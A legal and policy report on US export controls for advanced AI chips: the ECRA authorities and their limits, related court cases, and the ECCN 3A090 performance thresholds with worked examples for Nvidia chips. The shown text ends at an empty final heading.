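# Legal authorities for controlling exports of advanced computing hardware

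## How export control law works

Export controls are laws that restrict what may leave a country and who may receive it abroad. Governments apply them to weapons and to dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military or security uses. The chips that companies use to train and run advanced AI are dual-use items. In the United States, the main statute for such items is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, carries it out through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

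The stated reasons for controlling AI chips mostly concern China. BIS has reported that China could use advanced chips to modernize its military, develop nuclear weapons and conduct espionage, according to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report from Congress's audit office. Modeling a nuclear explosion, for instance, takes a great deal of computation, and faster chips make it easier. BIS issued its first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and revised them a year later. Shortly before the first rule, the National Security Advisor announced that the United States would try to keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. It had long used export controls to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. The newest controls respond to cloud computing, which lets customers use chips over the internet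 without owning them. When BIS (2026) announced a rule on such access in November, it said it wanted to stop companies from getting around the shipment limits through data centers in third countries.

### Statutes, regulations, licenses and guidance

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) explains that Congress has delegated part of that power to the executive branch through ECRA and other statutes. BIS has only the export powers that Congress has given it.

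Within that limit, BIS writes regulations that legally bind companies and individuals. It can change them quickly because ECRA lets it skip the step, usual for agencies, of publishing a proposed rule and taking comments before the rule takes effect. BIS relied on this exemption in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) to put a change into force on the day of publication. It issued the 2022 and 2023 chip rules in a similar way, so that it could enforce them before the comment period ended. GAO reports that one reason was to keep buyers from stockpiling chips in the meantime.

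A license is permission from BIS for a particular transaction and does not change the law for anyone else. It often carries conditions, such as a limit on where the buyer may use the goods. Breaking a condition violates the EAR.

Guidance explains the rules without adding to them. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* advises sellers on how to vet their customers but warns that this advice "does not change or interpret the EAR". BIS prints some of its advice among the regulations themselves, so a reader cannot always tell from where a passage appears whether it is binding. The opening part of the EAR, BIS's *General Information*, tells readers not to act solely on what it contains. Some of it was out of date in July 2025, when its section on statutory authority still described the EAR as designed mainly to implement a 1979 act that Congress had repealed in 2018.

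### From emergency powers to a permanent statute

Congress first gave the President modern export control powers in 1940, for military equipment, and extended them to civilian goods during World War II. The Export Control Act of 1949 created the first comprehensive peacetime system, aimed largely at the Soviet bloc. Its successors, the Export Administration Acts of 1969 and 1979, loosened the controls after complaints that American firms were losing sales to European and Japanese competitors.

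All of these peacetime acts were temporary, and from the 1970s Congress repeatedly let them expire. When the 1969 act lapsed in 1976, President Ford kept the controls in force under a 1917 statute on trade with wartime enemies. Later Presidents turned to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a President regulate foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. This began as a stopgap, but according to Fergusson and colleagues, IEEPA sustained the system for nearly 24 years, from 1994 to 2018, apart from a ten-month revival of the 1979 act. During that time, the ordinary licensing of machine tools and computers depended on a declared emergency.

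ECRA ended this in August 2018. It repealed the 1979 act, kept the existing regulations in force and, unlike its predecessors, has no expiry date. It also retains a limit from the emergency years. With some exceptions, BIS may not use ECRA to control things that IEEPA bars the President from regulating, such as informational materials.

### What each statute covers

ECRA did not replace IEEPA, which remains the basis for most economic sanctions, and weapons have a statute of their own, the Arms Export Control Act (AECA). (Nuclear material and reactors come under yet another law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.)

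| Statute | What it covers | Lead agency | Main rules and lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECRA (2018) | Dual-use items and some less sensitive military items | Commerce (BIS) | EAR; Commerce Control List |
| AECA (1976) | Defense articles and defense services | State (Directorate of Defense Trade Controls) | International Traffic in Arms Regulations; US Munitions List |
| IEEPA (1977) | Nearly all economic transactions with a foreign interest, during a declared emergency | Treasury (Office of Foreign Assets Control) | Sanctions regulations; lists of blocked persons |

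The AECA requires a license for nearly every item on the Munitions List because of what the item is, whereas many ECRA controls depend on who will use an item and for what. The AECA rules also require any firm that makes a listed item to register with the State Department and pay a yearly fee, even if it never exports anything. The EAR impose no such general duty on makers of AI chips. IEEPA covers the broadest range of transactions of the three statutes, but the Supreme Court held in February 2026 that it does not authorize tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes.

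### The basic definitions

ECRA's controls apply to items, which the United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) defines as commodities, software or technology. It defines technology to include the information needed to develop, produce or use something.

An export is the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States by any means. The term also covers the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. Under this rule, an engineer in California who shows controlled chip designs to a visiting Chinese researcher has exported them to China. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person abroad. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country, even if the item does not move.

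Some controls apply to people and companies that count as US persons. A US person is a citizen or national, a permanent resident or other individual whom immigration law protects, a company organized under US law, or anyone in the United States. An American company's subsidiary incorporated in Singapore is not a US person under this definition. For ECRA's separate rules on foreign boycotts, Congress used a broader definition that includes foreign subsidiaries an American firm controls in fact.

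When one company sells a chip to another inside the United States, the sale meets none of the definitions of movement. It is not an export, because the chip stays in the country. This is true even if the buyer is foreign, because the deemed-export clause covers only technology and source code.

### The control list, the country groups and the Entity List

BIS lists controlled items in the Commerce Control List and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains how to read one. The first digit stands for one of ten categories, such as 3 for electronics and 4 for computers. The letter stands for the type of item, such as A for equipment and components. The remaining digits indicate the kind of control and distinguish one entry from the next. Advanced chips come under ECCN 3A090 and computers that contain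 them under 4A090. If the EAR cover an item but no entry describes it, the item receives the catch-all label EAR99.

Whether a listed item needs an export license usually depends on its destination and the reasons it is controlled. The seller checks a chart with countries down the side and reasons for control across the top, where an "X" means a license is required. BIS gives the example of a $10,000 item bound for Chad that is controlled for national security and antiterrorism reasons. Chad has an X in the relevant national security column but not in the antiterrorism column. One X is enough, so the seller needs a license unless a license exception applies. One exception covers this item only up to $5,000, so the seller would need a different exception to export it without a license.

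Other rules work through country groups, which sort countries by risk. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, while D:1 and D:4 reflect national security and missile technology concerns, respectively. BIS can quickly change the law for every exporter at once by moving a country to another group. It moved Burma into D:1 after the 2021 coup, and items that had been eligible for a license exception then needed a license.

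The Entity List names organizations and individuals. BIS first published it in 1997 to alert exporters to buyers who were diverting goods to weapons programs. BIS (2008) widened the grounds for listing to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, even if it involves nothing that the EAR cover. BIS's criteria for adding a name require "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decide who is on the list. Under BIS's procedures, they can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

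Fergusson and colleagues found that, for most listed parties, the license requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, even EAR99 goods, and BIS presumes that it will deny the license. Under BIS's current text, license exceptions are almost never available. The list held 1,644 entities in fiscal year 2020. A September 2025 rule would extend the restrictions to companies in which listed entities own at least 50 percent, but BIS has suspended it through January 10, 2027.

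Even with all these lists, only 0.4 percent of US exports by value, about $6.3 billion, required a license in 2019. BIS denied about 1 percent of the 32,993 applications for tangible goods that it reviewed that year, perhaps because exporters can often predict a refusal and do not apply. These figures predate the chip controls.

### Who does what in the government

Commerce runs the dual-use system through BIS, which issues the rules, decides on licenses and investigates violations. State, Defense and Energy can review any license application. If they disagree with BIS, they can appeal through a series of interagency committees and finally to the President. Energy also provides scientific expertise, including on semiconductors. Homeland Security and Justice take part in enforcement.

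Government bodies with no formal drafting role sometimes shape a rule. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written its November 2026 rule on remote access, although GAO lists Commerce as the only department that drafts the chip controls. BIS still had to issue the rule because the rule takes its legal force from the EAR.

### One server, from seller to data center

Suppose that in December 2026 a company in Texas sells a server full of advanced AI chips to a data center operator in Malaysia. The seller must first determine whether the EAR cover the server. They do, because it is in the United States and no other agency has exclusive control over it. The seller then classifies the server, most likely under 4A090 if the chips are powerful enough. A company may classify an item itself or ask BIS to do so, but an honest mistake by the company does not remove the need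 for a license.

Whether this sale needs a license depends first on the destination. Since November 19, 2026, advanced computing items have required a license for destinations in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The seller could ship without a license and report the transaction if the Malaysian data center belonged to a qualifying company with an American parent. It does not, so this sale needs a license.

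Even if the server were going to Germany, which is outside those groups, the seller would have to make sure that no party to the sale is on the Entity List or under an order denying it export privileges. It would also have to consider what the buyer will do with the server. The November rule requires a license for chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau. Much depends on what the seller knows. BIS advises that a seller may generally rely on what a customer says unless there are red flags, such as an order that does not fit the customer's business. A red flag creates a duty to inquire, and the seller may not avoid it by telling its sales staff to ask no questions.

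If no exception fits, the seller applies to BIS for a license. The outcome depends largely on the license review policy, which is the standard BIS applies to that kind of application. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the license unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. Case-by-case review has no such presumption. The choice of policy can determine whether sellers have a market at all. The Congressional Research Service reports that some lawyers described the presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 chip as effectively a ban on sales to China. BIS moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review in January 2026.

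After getting the license, the seller files export data in the government's Automated Export System. The filing gives the license number, the ECCN and a description matching the one on the license. The seller also puts a notice about the export restrictions on the invoice that travels with the shipment, and must keep its records of the transaction for five years. If the Malaysian operator later sends the server to Thailand, that is a reexport and may need a new license. But BIS tells reexporters that they don't have to make the export filing. Unless a license condition requires a report, the US government therefore has a record of the server leaving Texas but no routine record of where it goes afterward.

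Customs and Border Protection can stop the server at the port. BIS agents and embassy officials can visit the buyer before BIS grants the license, and again after delivery to check whether the server is where it should be. They cannot do this everywhere. Fergusson and colleagues reported that BIS had export control officers in seven foreign countries in 2021. If officials find a suspected crime during a visit, BIS refers the case to the Justice Department.

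## What the Export Control Reform Act authorizes

BIS's powers over a sale like the one to Malaysia come from a few sections of ECRA. Section 4811 states the purposes of export controls. Section 4812 requires the President to impose them, section 4813 gives the Secretary of Commerce the means to carry them out, and section 4817 adds a separate procedure for new technologies. Congress wrote most of these powers broadly. It also set limits on them, but section 4821 largely prevents courts from enforcing those limits.

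### Purposes that pull in different directions

Section 4811 of the United States Code sets a policy of using export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy and "only to the extent necessary". The government may restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential and so harm US security. It may also restrict items when necessary to advance US foreign policy significantly or to meet an international obligation.

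The Act also lists more specific purposes, including keeping items from being used in weapons proliferation, terrorism, military programs that pose a threat, and attacks on critical infrastructure. Congress also wanted controls to preserve US military superiority, strengthen the defense industry and carry out foreign policy, including the protection of human rights. Several of these purposes apply to AI chips. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) first imposed broad controls on advanced chips, it cited weapons of mass destruction, military modernization and human rights abuses. The bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) gave more detail on the military concern, explaining that AI can make decisions and logistics faster and more accurate, and that armed forces can use it for radar and jamming.

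Other parts of the policy give reasons to limit controls. Congress found that national security requires American leadership in science and manufacturing, and that this leadership requires American firms to be competitive in world markets. The government must keep evaluating how its controls affect both. Congress also found that controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective when buyers can easily get the item elsewhere. A chip rule that may slow a rival's military research can therefore also damage American competitiveness, because American chipmakers lose sales that would have funded their next designs.

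Paragraph 11 makes this harder by allowing the government to use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it. Taken literally, that would require every rule to advance military superiority, competitiveness, coordination with allies and all the other objectives at once, which hardly any rule could do. A more workable reading is that BIS must consider all of the objectives, though the text doesn't put it that way.

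In *AI Export Controls*, a student note in a Berkeley law journal, Cremean (2025) argues that the economic paragraphs widen BIS's power by letting it treat a threat to US market leadership as a security problem, but also narrow that power by requiring BIS to weigh the commercial damage its own controls do. She thinks existing controls on AI hardware bring only limited benefits, even if BIS carries them out efficiently.

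### The command to control exports

Under section 4812, the President "shall control" exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items subject to US jurisdiction, whether by US persons or foreign persons. The President must also control certain activities of US persons, but this power is much narrower.

The word "shall" makes this a duty. But Congress named no chip, performance threshold or destination in section 4812, and it allowed the Secretary to create exceptions to license requirements. The executive branch can therefore decide how strict most controls should be, so BIS could ease its review policy for the H200 in January 2026 without a new act of Congress.

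The controls apply regardless of a transaction's commercial form. Congress told the President to apply them to movements within a company, voluntary transfers and joint ventures as well as to ordinary sales. A cloud company that ships servers to its own data center in Singapore is exporting them even though it has not sold them.

### The sixteen powers in section 4813(a)

The Secretary of Commerce exercises the President's authority in consultation with State, Defense, Energy and other agencies. Section 4813(a) lists sixteen things that the Secretary "shall" do, so they are duties as well as powers.

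| Function | Paragraphs | What the Secretary does |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | 1, 2 | Keeps a list of controlled items and a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten US security and foreign policy |
| Prohibiting and licensing | 3, 4, 5, 14 | Prohibits unauthorized shipments, restricts shipments to listed persons, requires licenses, sets conditions and creates exceptions |
| Compliance and information | 7, 8 | Requires compliance measures and obtains necessary information |
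| Identifying items | 9 | Requires identification of controlled items where feasible |
| Inspecting and seizing | 10, 11 | Searches, detains or seizes items and monitors shipments |
| Individual notice | 15 | Informs a particular person that an export needs a license |
| Advice and public information | 6, 12, 13 | Assesses whether foreign substitutes exist, informs the public of changes and appoints technical advisers |
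| Residual power | 16 | Takes any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit |

Paragraph 5 allows the Secretary to impose license conditions on foreign persons as well as Americans. BIS can therefore make a license for the Malaysian sale depend on what the data center operator does after delivery. It can also suspend or revoke a license.

The information power in paragraph 8 covers US and foreign persons, but only for information "necessary to carry out this subchapter". That leaves room for dispute about companies that hold chips in the United States and export nothing. Paragraph 9 similarly lets the Secretary require identification only "to the extent feasible" and to help enforcement. Congress did not define identification. A serial number in an export filing would seem to qualify, and perhaps a marking on the chip would too, but a manufacturer could object that a costly technical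 requirement was not feasible.

Under paragraph 10, officials can inspect or seize controlled items, as well as a ship or truck they believe is carrying items exported, or about to be exported, in violation of the rules. They can also issue temporary denial orders, which cut off dealings in the items.

Paragraph 15 supports what exporters call an is-informed letter, a notice from BIS telling a named company that a particular transaction needs a license. BIS can send one without amending the EAR, which is faster than writing a rule, but the letter binds only the company that receives it. If no other control applies, a competitor can keep shipping a similar chip until BIS sends it a letter too or publishes a general rule.

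Paragraph 16 lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter" if no law prohibits it. The action need not be one that Congress foresaw or mentioned elsewhere. In 2022, a court relied on this paragraph to decide the most important case on the Entity List.

### Emerging and foundational technologies

Section 4817 requires the President to lead a continuing interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not already covered by certain older control systems. The agencies draw on public and classified information, reviews of foreign investments, and outside advisers. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. The process must include a public comment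 period.

Once the agencies identify a technology, the Secretary must set appropriate controls. With some exceptions, these must include a license requirement for countries under a US embargo. Arms embargoes count, so the requirement covers China. The State Department must then propose the same control to the international groups that coordinate export rules. If a group does not adopt it within three years, the responsible US agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping the US control anyway.

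BIS began to use this process for AI in 2018, when, according to Cremean, it published a notice suggesting possible controls on fourteen categories of technology, including AI. Commenters objected, arguing that BIS should target specific technologies instead of whole categories whose security effects nobody had evaluated. BIS then issued few controls on AI software and concentrated on hardware. Cremean judges the hardware controls by the three considerations in section 4817, as though they governed any control on AI.

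The chip rules probably rest on the general authority in sections 4812 and 4813. The reasons BIS gave in 2022 match the purposes in section 4811, and its timetable did not resemble section 4817's process of identifying technologies and then controlling them. According to the law firm Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), the restrictions took effect in stages on October 7, 12 and 21, while the public had until December 12 to comment. ECRA also defines technology as information, which makes a finished chip a commodity. This evidence is not conclusive, because section 4817 allows interim controls before a full rule, and its exceptions mention finished items and equipment, so Congress did not keep strictly to its own definition.

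The choice of authority affects what BIS must do. Under section 4817, it would have to weigh the three considerations and hear from the public, but the Secretary need not require a license when a company sells a finished item that it generally makes available to its customers. Most AI chips would fit that description. Under the general authority, BIS avoids the special process but remains subject to section 4811's instruction to consider the economy and go no further than necessary.

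### Limits in the text

The clearest prohibition on using this authority is in section 4813(b), which carries over IEEPA's exemptions for personal communications, humanitarian donations, informational materials and ordinary travel. The President can lift the exemption for donations by formal determination. These exemptions hardly affect chips and servers, though a dispute over published software or research might depend on them.

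Section 4812 gives the President a power over US persons and a general power to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The general power therefore does not cover a sale of chips within the United States, or a service that moves no item and releases no technology.

The power over US persons partly fills that gap, since it covers what Americans do anywhere in the world even if they ship nothing. Congress limited it to a closed list, however. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*, covers activities relating to:

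- nuclear explosive devices
- missiles
- chemical or biological weapons
- whole plants for making chemical weapons precursors
- foreign maritime nuclear projects
- foreign military, security or intelligence services

The last entry originally covered only foreign military intelligence services. Congress expanded it on December 23, 2022, about eleven weeks after BIS announced its first chip rule.

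### An American engineer in a Chinese chip factory

Suppose an American engineer flies to a chip factory in China and repairs a Japanese-made machine that the EAR do not cover. She brings no parts, and she passes on no technology that the EAR cover. Because she has transferred nothing that BIS could control under its general power, BIS can require a license only by treating her work as an activity of a US person.

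BIS has done this in a regulation, 15 CFR 744.6. Thompson Hine reported that since October 12, 2022, it has restricted the support that US persons may give to making chips at certain Chinese factories. The regulation covers only activities that other license requirements do not already cover, according to its opening paragraph in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations (*Restrictions on Specific Activities of "U.S. Persons"*). A version that BIS had posted by 2024 applied to listed types of chipmaking equipment in China even if the equipment was not subject to the EAR, and regardless of who used it or why. It also applied to some work for factories where the US person did not know whether advanced chips were in production. If the Japanese machine is one of the listed types, the engineer will probably need a license.

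It is less clear that Congress authorized BIS to restrict an engineer's work on chipmaking. Chipmaking is not on the statute's closed list, so BIS has to connect the work to something that is. Of the three dangers BIS cited in October 2022, only weapons of mass destruction clearly matched the list at that time. Military modernization overlapped with the list only where it involved military intelligence, and human rights abuses were not on it.

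BIS could rely on sections 4813(d) and (e) to link work on chips to weapons. These require US persons to get a license for activities that "may support" the design, production or use of the listed weapons, and allow the Secretary to announce such a requirement by regulation. Because the activity only has to be one that "may" support these weapons, BIS does not have to show that a particular factory's chips will end up in a weapons laboratory. A faster chip could help scientists model a nuclear explosion, so an engineer who helps make faster chips could be supporting weapons design.

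An opponent would reply that almost any industrial work, including at a steel mill or a power station, might support a weapon in this sense, so the closed list would exclude very little. The opponent could add that section 4812 refers to activities "relating to specific" weapons and services, which suggests a closer connection than a general possibility of misuse.

The December 2022 amendment gives BIS a better argument for applying the rule to factories that supply the Chinese military or security services, but it helps less with factories whose customers are mostly civilian. Congress also did not add those services to the weapons provisions in section 4813(d), so BIS would have to rely on section 4812 itself for them. The rule is probably defensible for the most advanced factories, but its legal basis is weaker than that of a rule on shipping the chips.

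### What section 4821 leaves to the courts

A company that thinks a federal rule exceeds the statute can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Section 4821 exempts export control from most of the APA, including its provisions on judicial review, and lets BIS put rules into effect without first taking public comment. Congress kept the right to a formal agency hearing in civil penalty and foreign boycott cases. It also required the President to notify two congressional committees of proposed changes to the EAR in advance and to explain them.

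A company that cannot sue under the APA can still claim that BIS acted ultra vires, meaning beyond its legal powers. Courts developed this kind of claim long before the APA, and it is very hard to win. FedEx brought such a claim after paying $500,000 to settle 53 alleged export violations, objecting that Commerce held it liable for assisting violations even if it did not know about them.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit rejected FedEx's claim on July 8, 2022. Judge Millett (2022) wrote in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* that, for such a claim to succeed, the agency must plainly exceed its powers and violate a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary legal error is not enough. FedEx had argued for a less demanding test because Congress had removed only APA review. Millett replied that this would restore the lawsuit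 Congress had ruled out.

Eleven days later, the same court applied this test to the Entity List. Changji Esquel, a textile company, runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, where the United States has accused China of imprisoning Uyghurs and forcing them to work. Commerce added the company to the list in 2020, alleging that it used forced labor, which the company denied. The company asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order suspending the listing while the case continued.

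The company had a strong statutory argument. Section 4813(a)(2) directs the Secretary to list foreign persons who pose a threat "pursuant to the policy set forth in section 4811(2)(A)". That subparagraph covers weapons, terrorism, military programs and critical infrastructure, while human rights appear only in subparagraph (D). The company concluded that Congress had not allowed Commerce to list anyone for human rights abuses.

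In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022) relied on the residual power in paragraph 16. He reasoned that listing a human rights abuser helps carry out the statute, because protecting human rights is one of the purposes of export controls. Paragraph 2 does not authorize such a listing, but it does not prohibit one. The company's lawyers had also conceded that Commerce could probably create a separate list of human rights abusers.

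The company then argued that paragraph 16 would make paragraph 2 pointless if it allowed the Secretary to list anyone for any statutory purpose. Katsas answered that paragraph 2 requires the Secretary to list people who pose the threats in subparagraph (A), while paragraph 16 lets the Secretary list others when this is necessary to carry out the statute. The court also gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign affairs and national security. It upheld the trial court's refusal to grant the injunction, because the company was unlikely to succeed.

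This reasoning gives BIS broad discretion over chips. The goal of preserving US military superiority is in subparagraph (B) of the policy, which paragraph 2 does not mention. After *Changji Esquel*, BIS can argue that paragraph 16 allows it to list a Chinese chip designer on that ground alone, without tying the firm to a particular weapon or military program.

### Whether Loper Bright changes this

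Cremean expects courts to keep upholding export controls, including those on AI, because judges have long treated them as matters for experts and challengers have usually lost. She is probably right about the outcome, but her account of the law has two errors. She calls FedEx's case the only challenge since Congress passed ECRA, which overlooks *Changji Esquel*. She also says that courts ask whether BIS was "arbitrary and capricious", but section 4821 removes that APA test. The trial court in FedEx's case did ask whether the rule was rational, but it was considering a constitutional claim that FedEx dropped on appeal. The appeals court's test for the remaining claim favors the government more than the one Cremean describes.

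The main reason to doubt her prediction is *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the June 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Under *Chevron*, decided in 1984, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, sees a threat to BIS because so many of its decisions rest on the broad phrase "national security". In 2018, for instance, BIS put the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List, citing a risk to national security, but Moloney thinks the main concern was the survival of American chipmakers. A court that looked for the best meaning of the phrase might not accept every economic threat as a security threat.

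Moloney models this closer review on *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a 2024 decision by another federal appeals court. The Treasury had used IEEPA to block what it considered foreign "property". The judges consulted dictionaries from the time of the statute, earlier cases, the agency's definition and the surrounding words, and concluded that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs also suggests that judges will enforce the limits in statutes that govern foreign commerce. Moloney still expects courts to uphold BIS's broad reading of national security, partly because the bureau's listings depend on expert findings of fact.

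*Loper Bright* is also of little use in a suit against BIS. The Supreme Court relied on the APA's instruction that reviewing courts decide questions of law, and ECRA makes the section containing that instruction inapplicable. *Van Loon* and the tariff case arose under IEEPA, so section 4821 did not apply. BIS's 2022 win did not depend on *Chevron*. Judge Katsas wrote that ultra vires review is more deferential to the agency than *Chevron* was, and the special deference on foreign affairs comes from a separate line of cases.

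*Loper Bright* weakens one part of *Changji Esquel*. Katsas discounted the company's argument from silence partly because courts presume that Congress leaves unanswered questions to an agency's reasonable discretion. *Chevron* rested on a similar presumption, which the Supreme Court has now rejected. A court might therefore take the closed list of US-person activities more seriously than the D.C. Circuit took the link between paragraph 2 and subparagraph (A). But a company suing BIS would still have to find a clear and mandatory prohibition, and a list of what the President shall control is not quite one. The instruction to use controls "only to the extent necessary" would be even harder to enforce, because it calls for judgment about what is necessary. The IEEPA exemptions offer a better basis for a claim because they prohibit BIS from doing certain things.

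The outcome could be different in a criminal case. If prosecutors charged the American engineer with violating 15 CFR 744.6, she could argue in her defense that Congress never authorized the rule, and the judge would have to decide what the closed list means. She would not need to sue under the APA or prove that BIS had made an extreme error. Defendants have had little success against export rules so far, but most of those in the cases Cremean collected argued that the rules were too vague, not that BIS lacked the power to make them.

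## Which chips are controlled

ECRA leaves BIS to decide what counts as an advanced chip, and BIS wrote a numerical test into ECCN 3A090. The test measures how fast a chip can calculate and how much of that speed it delivers per unit of silicon area. BIS replaced an earlier version in 2023, after Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, changed its products to fall outside that version.

### Measuring a chip's performance

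AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. The basic step is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, which engineers call a multiply-accumulate. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which sets out ECCN 3A090 in full, uses this step to define total processing performance (TPP):

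TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates, in trillions, that the chip could in theory perform each second. The 2 follows an industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers that the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, the seller adds up their TPPs.

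Multiplying by the bit length lets BIS compare chips that work at different levels of precision. Many chips can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so their TPP is roughly the same at both precisions. In BIS's example, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. When a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, BIS uses the highest value.

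Nvidia's H100, a data center chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the seller doesn't double it. The H100's TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for "sparse" matrices, where the chip saves time by skipping zeros, but BIS tells sellers to use the figure for dense matrices instead.

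The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters. A die is a single piece of silicon, and only dies with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which most advanced chips use, count toward the area. The H100's die covers about 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of about 19.

Without a density limit, a designer could sell smaller chips that each stayed under the TPP threshold, and customers could buy more of them. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 on a die of 400 square millimeters has a density of 10, so it comes under 3A090 even though its TPP is below 4,800.

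### The thresholds

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

These are the numbers BIS printed in February 2025. Morrison Foerster's list of the changes in the November 2026 rule includes none to them.

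The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold in 3A090.a.1. Nvidia's B300, which reached customers in 2025, performs about 15,000 trillion dense operations per second on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of 60,000. That figure applies because it is higher than the roughly 40,000 given by the chip's 8-bit speed.

The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule, meets none of the thresholds. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368, which is 32 points below the limit in 3A090.b.1. Nvidia built it on the same large die as the H100 and switched off much of the circuitry. BIS counts the whole die when calculating density, so the H20's density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold in 3A090.b.2. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs at least 750 square millimeters of silicon to stay below that threshold.

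For chips with a TPP below 4,800, the entry applies only to those designed or marketed for data centers. A gaming chip and a data center chip with identical performance can therefore be classified differently. At 4,800 or more, the entry covers gaming chips too. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has a TPP of about 5,300 and falls under 3A090.a, although BIS has created license exceptions for chips of this kind.

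ECCN 4A090 has no thresholds of its own. A computer comes under 4A090.a if any chip inside it meets 3A090.a, and under 4A090.b if any chip meets 3A090.b. BIS does not add the chips' performance together when classifying the computer. A server with eight H20s has a combined TPP of nearly 19,000, more than a single H100, but stays outside 4A090 because none of its chips meets 3A090.a or 3A090.b.

Some chips and computers already fall under another entry, for example because they contain encryption. BIS added a ".z" paragraph to nine such entries for products that also meet the advanced computing thresholds. A server might therefore be classified under 5A002.z instead of 4A090, and a seller who searched only for 4A090 would miss it.

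### Why BIS changed the test

Under the original version, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip had to meet two main conditions to be controlled. Its computing performance, which BIS calculated in much the same way as today, had to be 4,800 or more. Its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second.

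BIS included interconnect speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly share their results. A chip with slow connections is less useful for this, even if it calculates quickly by itself. The A100, Nvidia's leading data center chip before the H100, narrowly met the thresholds for control, with a TPP of 4,992 and an interconnect speed of 600.

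Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. Nvidia cut the chips' interconnect speed to 400 gigabytes per second but left their computing speed for AI work unchanged. The H800 still had a TPP of about 15,800, but Nvidia could sell it to China without a license under 3A090.

Slower connections were a limited obstacle, because programmers can have chips exchange data while they calculate. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models mostly on H800s and H20s, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that favors stricter controls. IFP says the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it.

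The October 2023 rule dropped the interconnect condition but kept the 4,800 threshold for computing speed, so the A800 and H800 now met 3A090.a on speed alone. BIS (2023) wrote that it had worked extensively with its technical advisory committees on the new parameters and wanted to simplify the calculation. One public comment had said that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule, though BIS disagreed.

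BIS also extended the license requirement beyond China and Macau to most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and to companies elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. This made it harder to buy chips through a neighboring country or a foreign subsidiary.

The new test omits interconnect speed, which had helped to separate chips for large AI clusters from chips for other uses. As a result, 3A090 covered products like the RTX 4090, which few developers would choose for training a large model, and BIS had to write exceptions to allow exports of some of them.

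### What TPP leaves out

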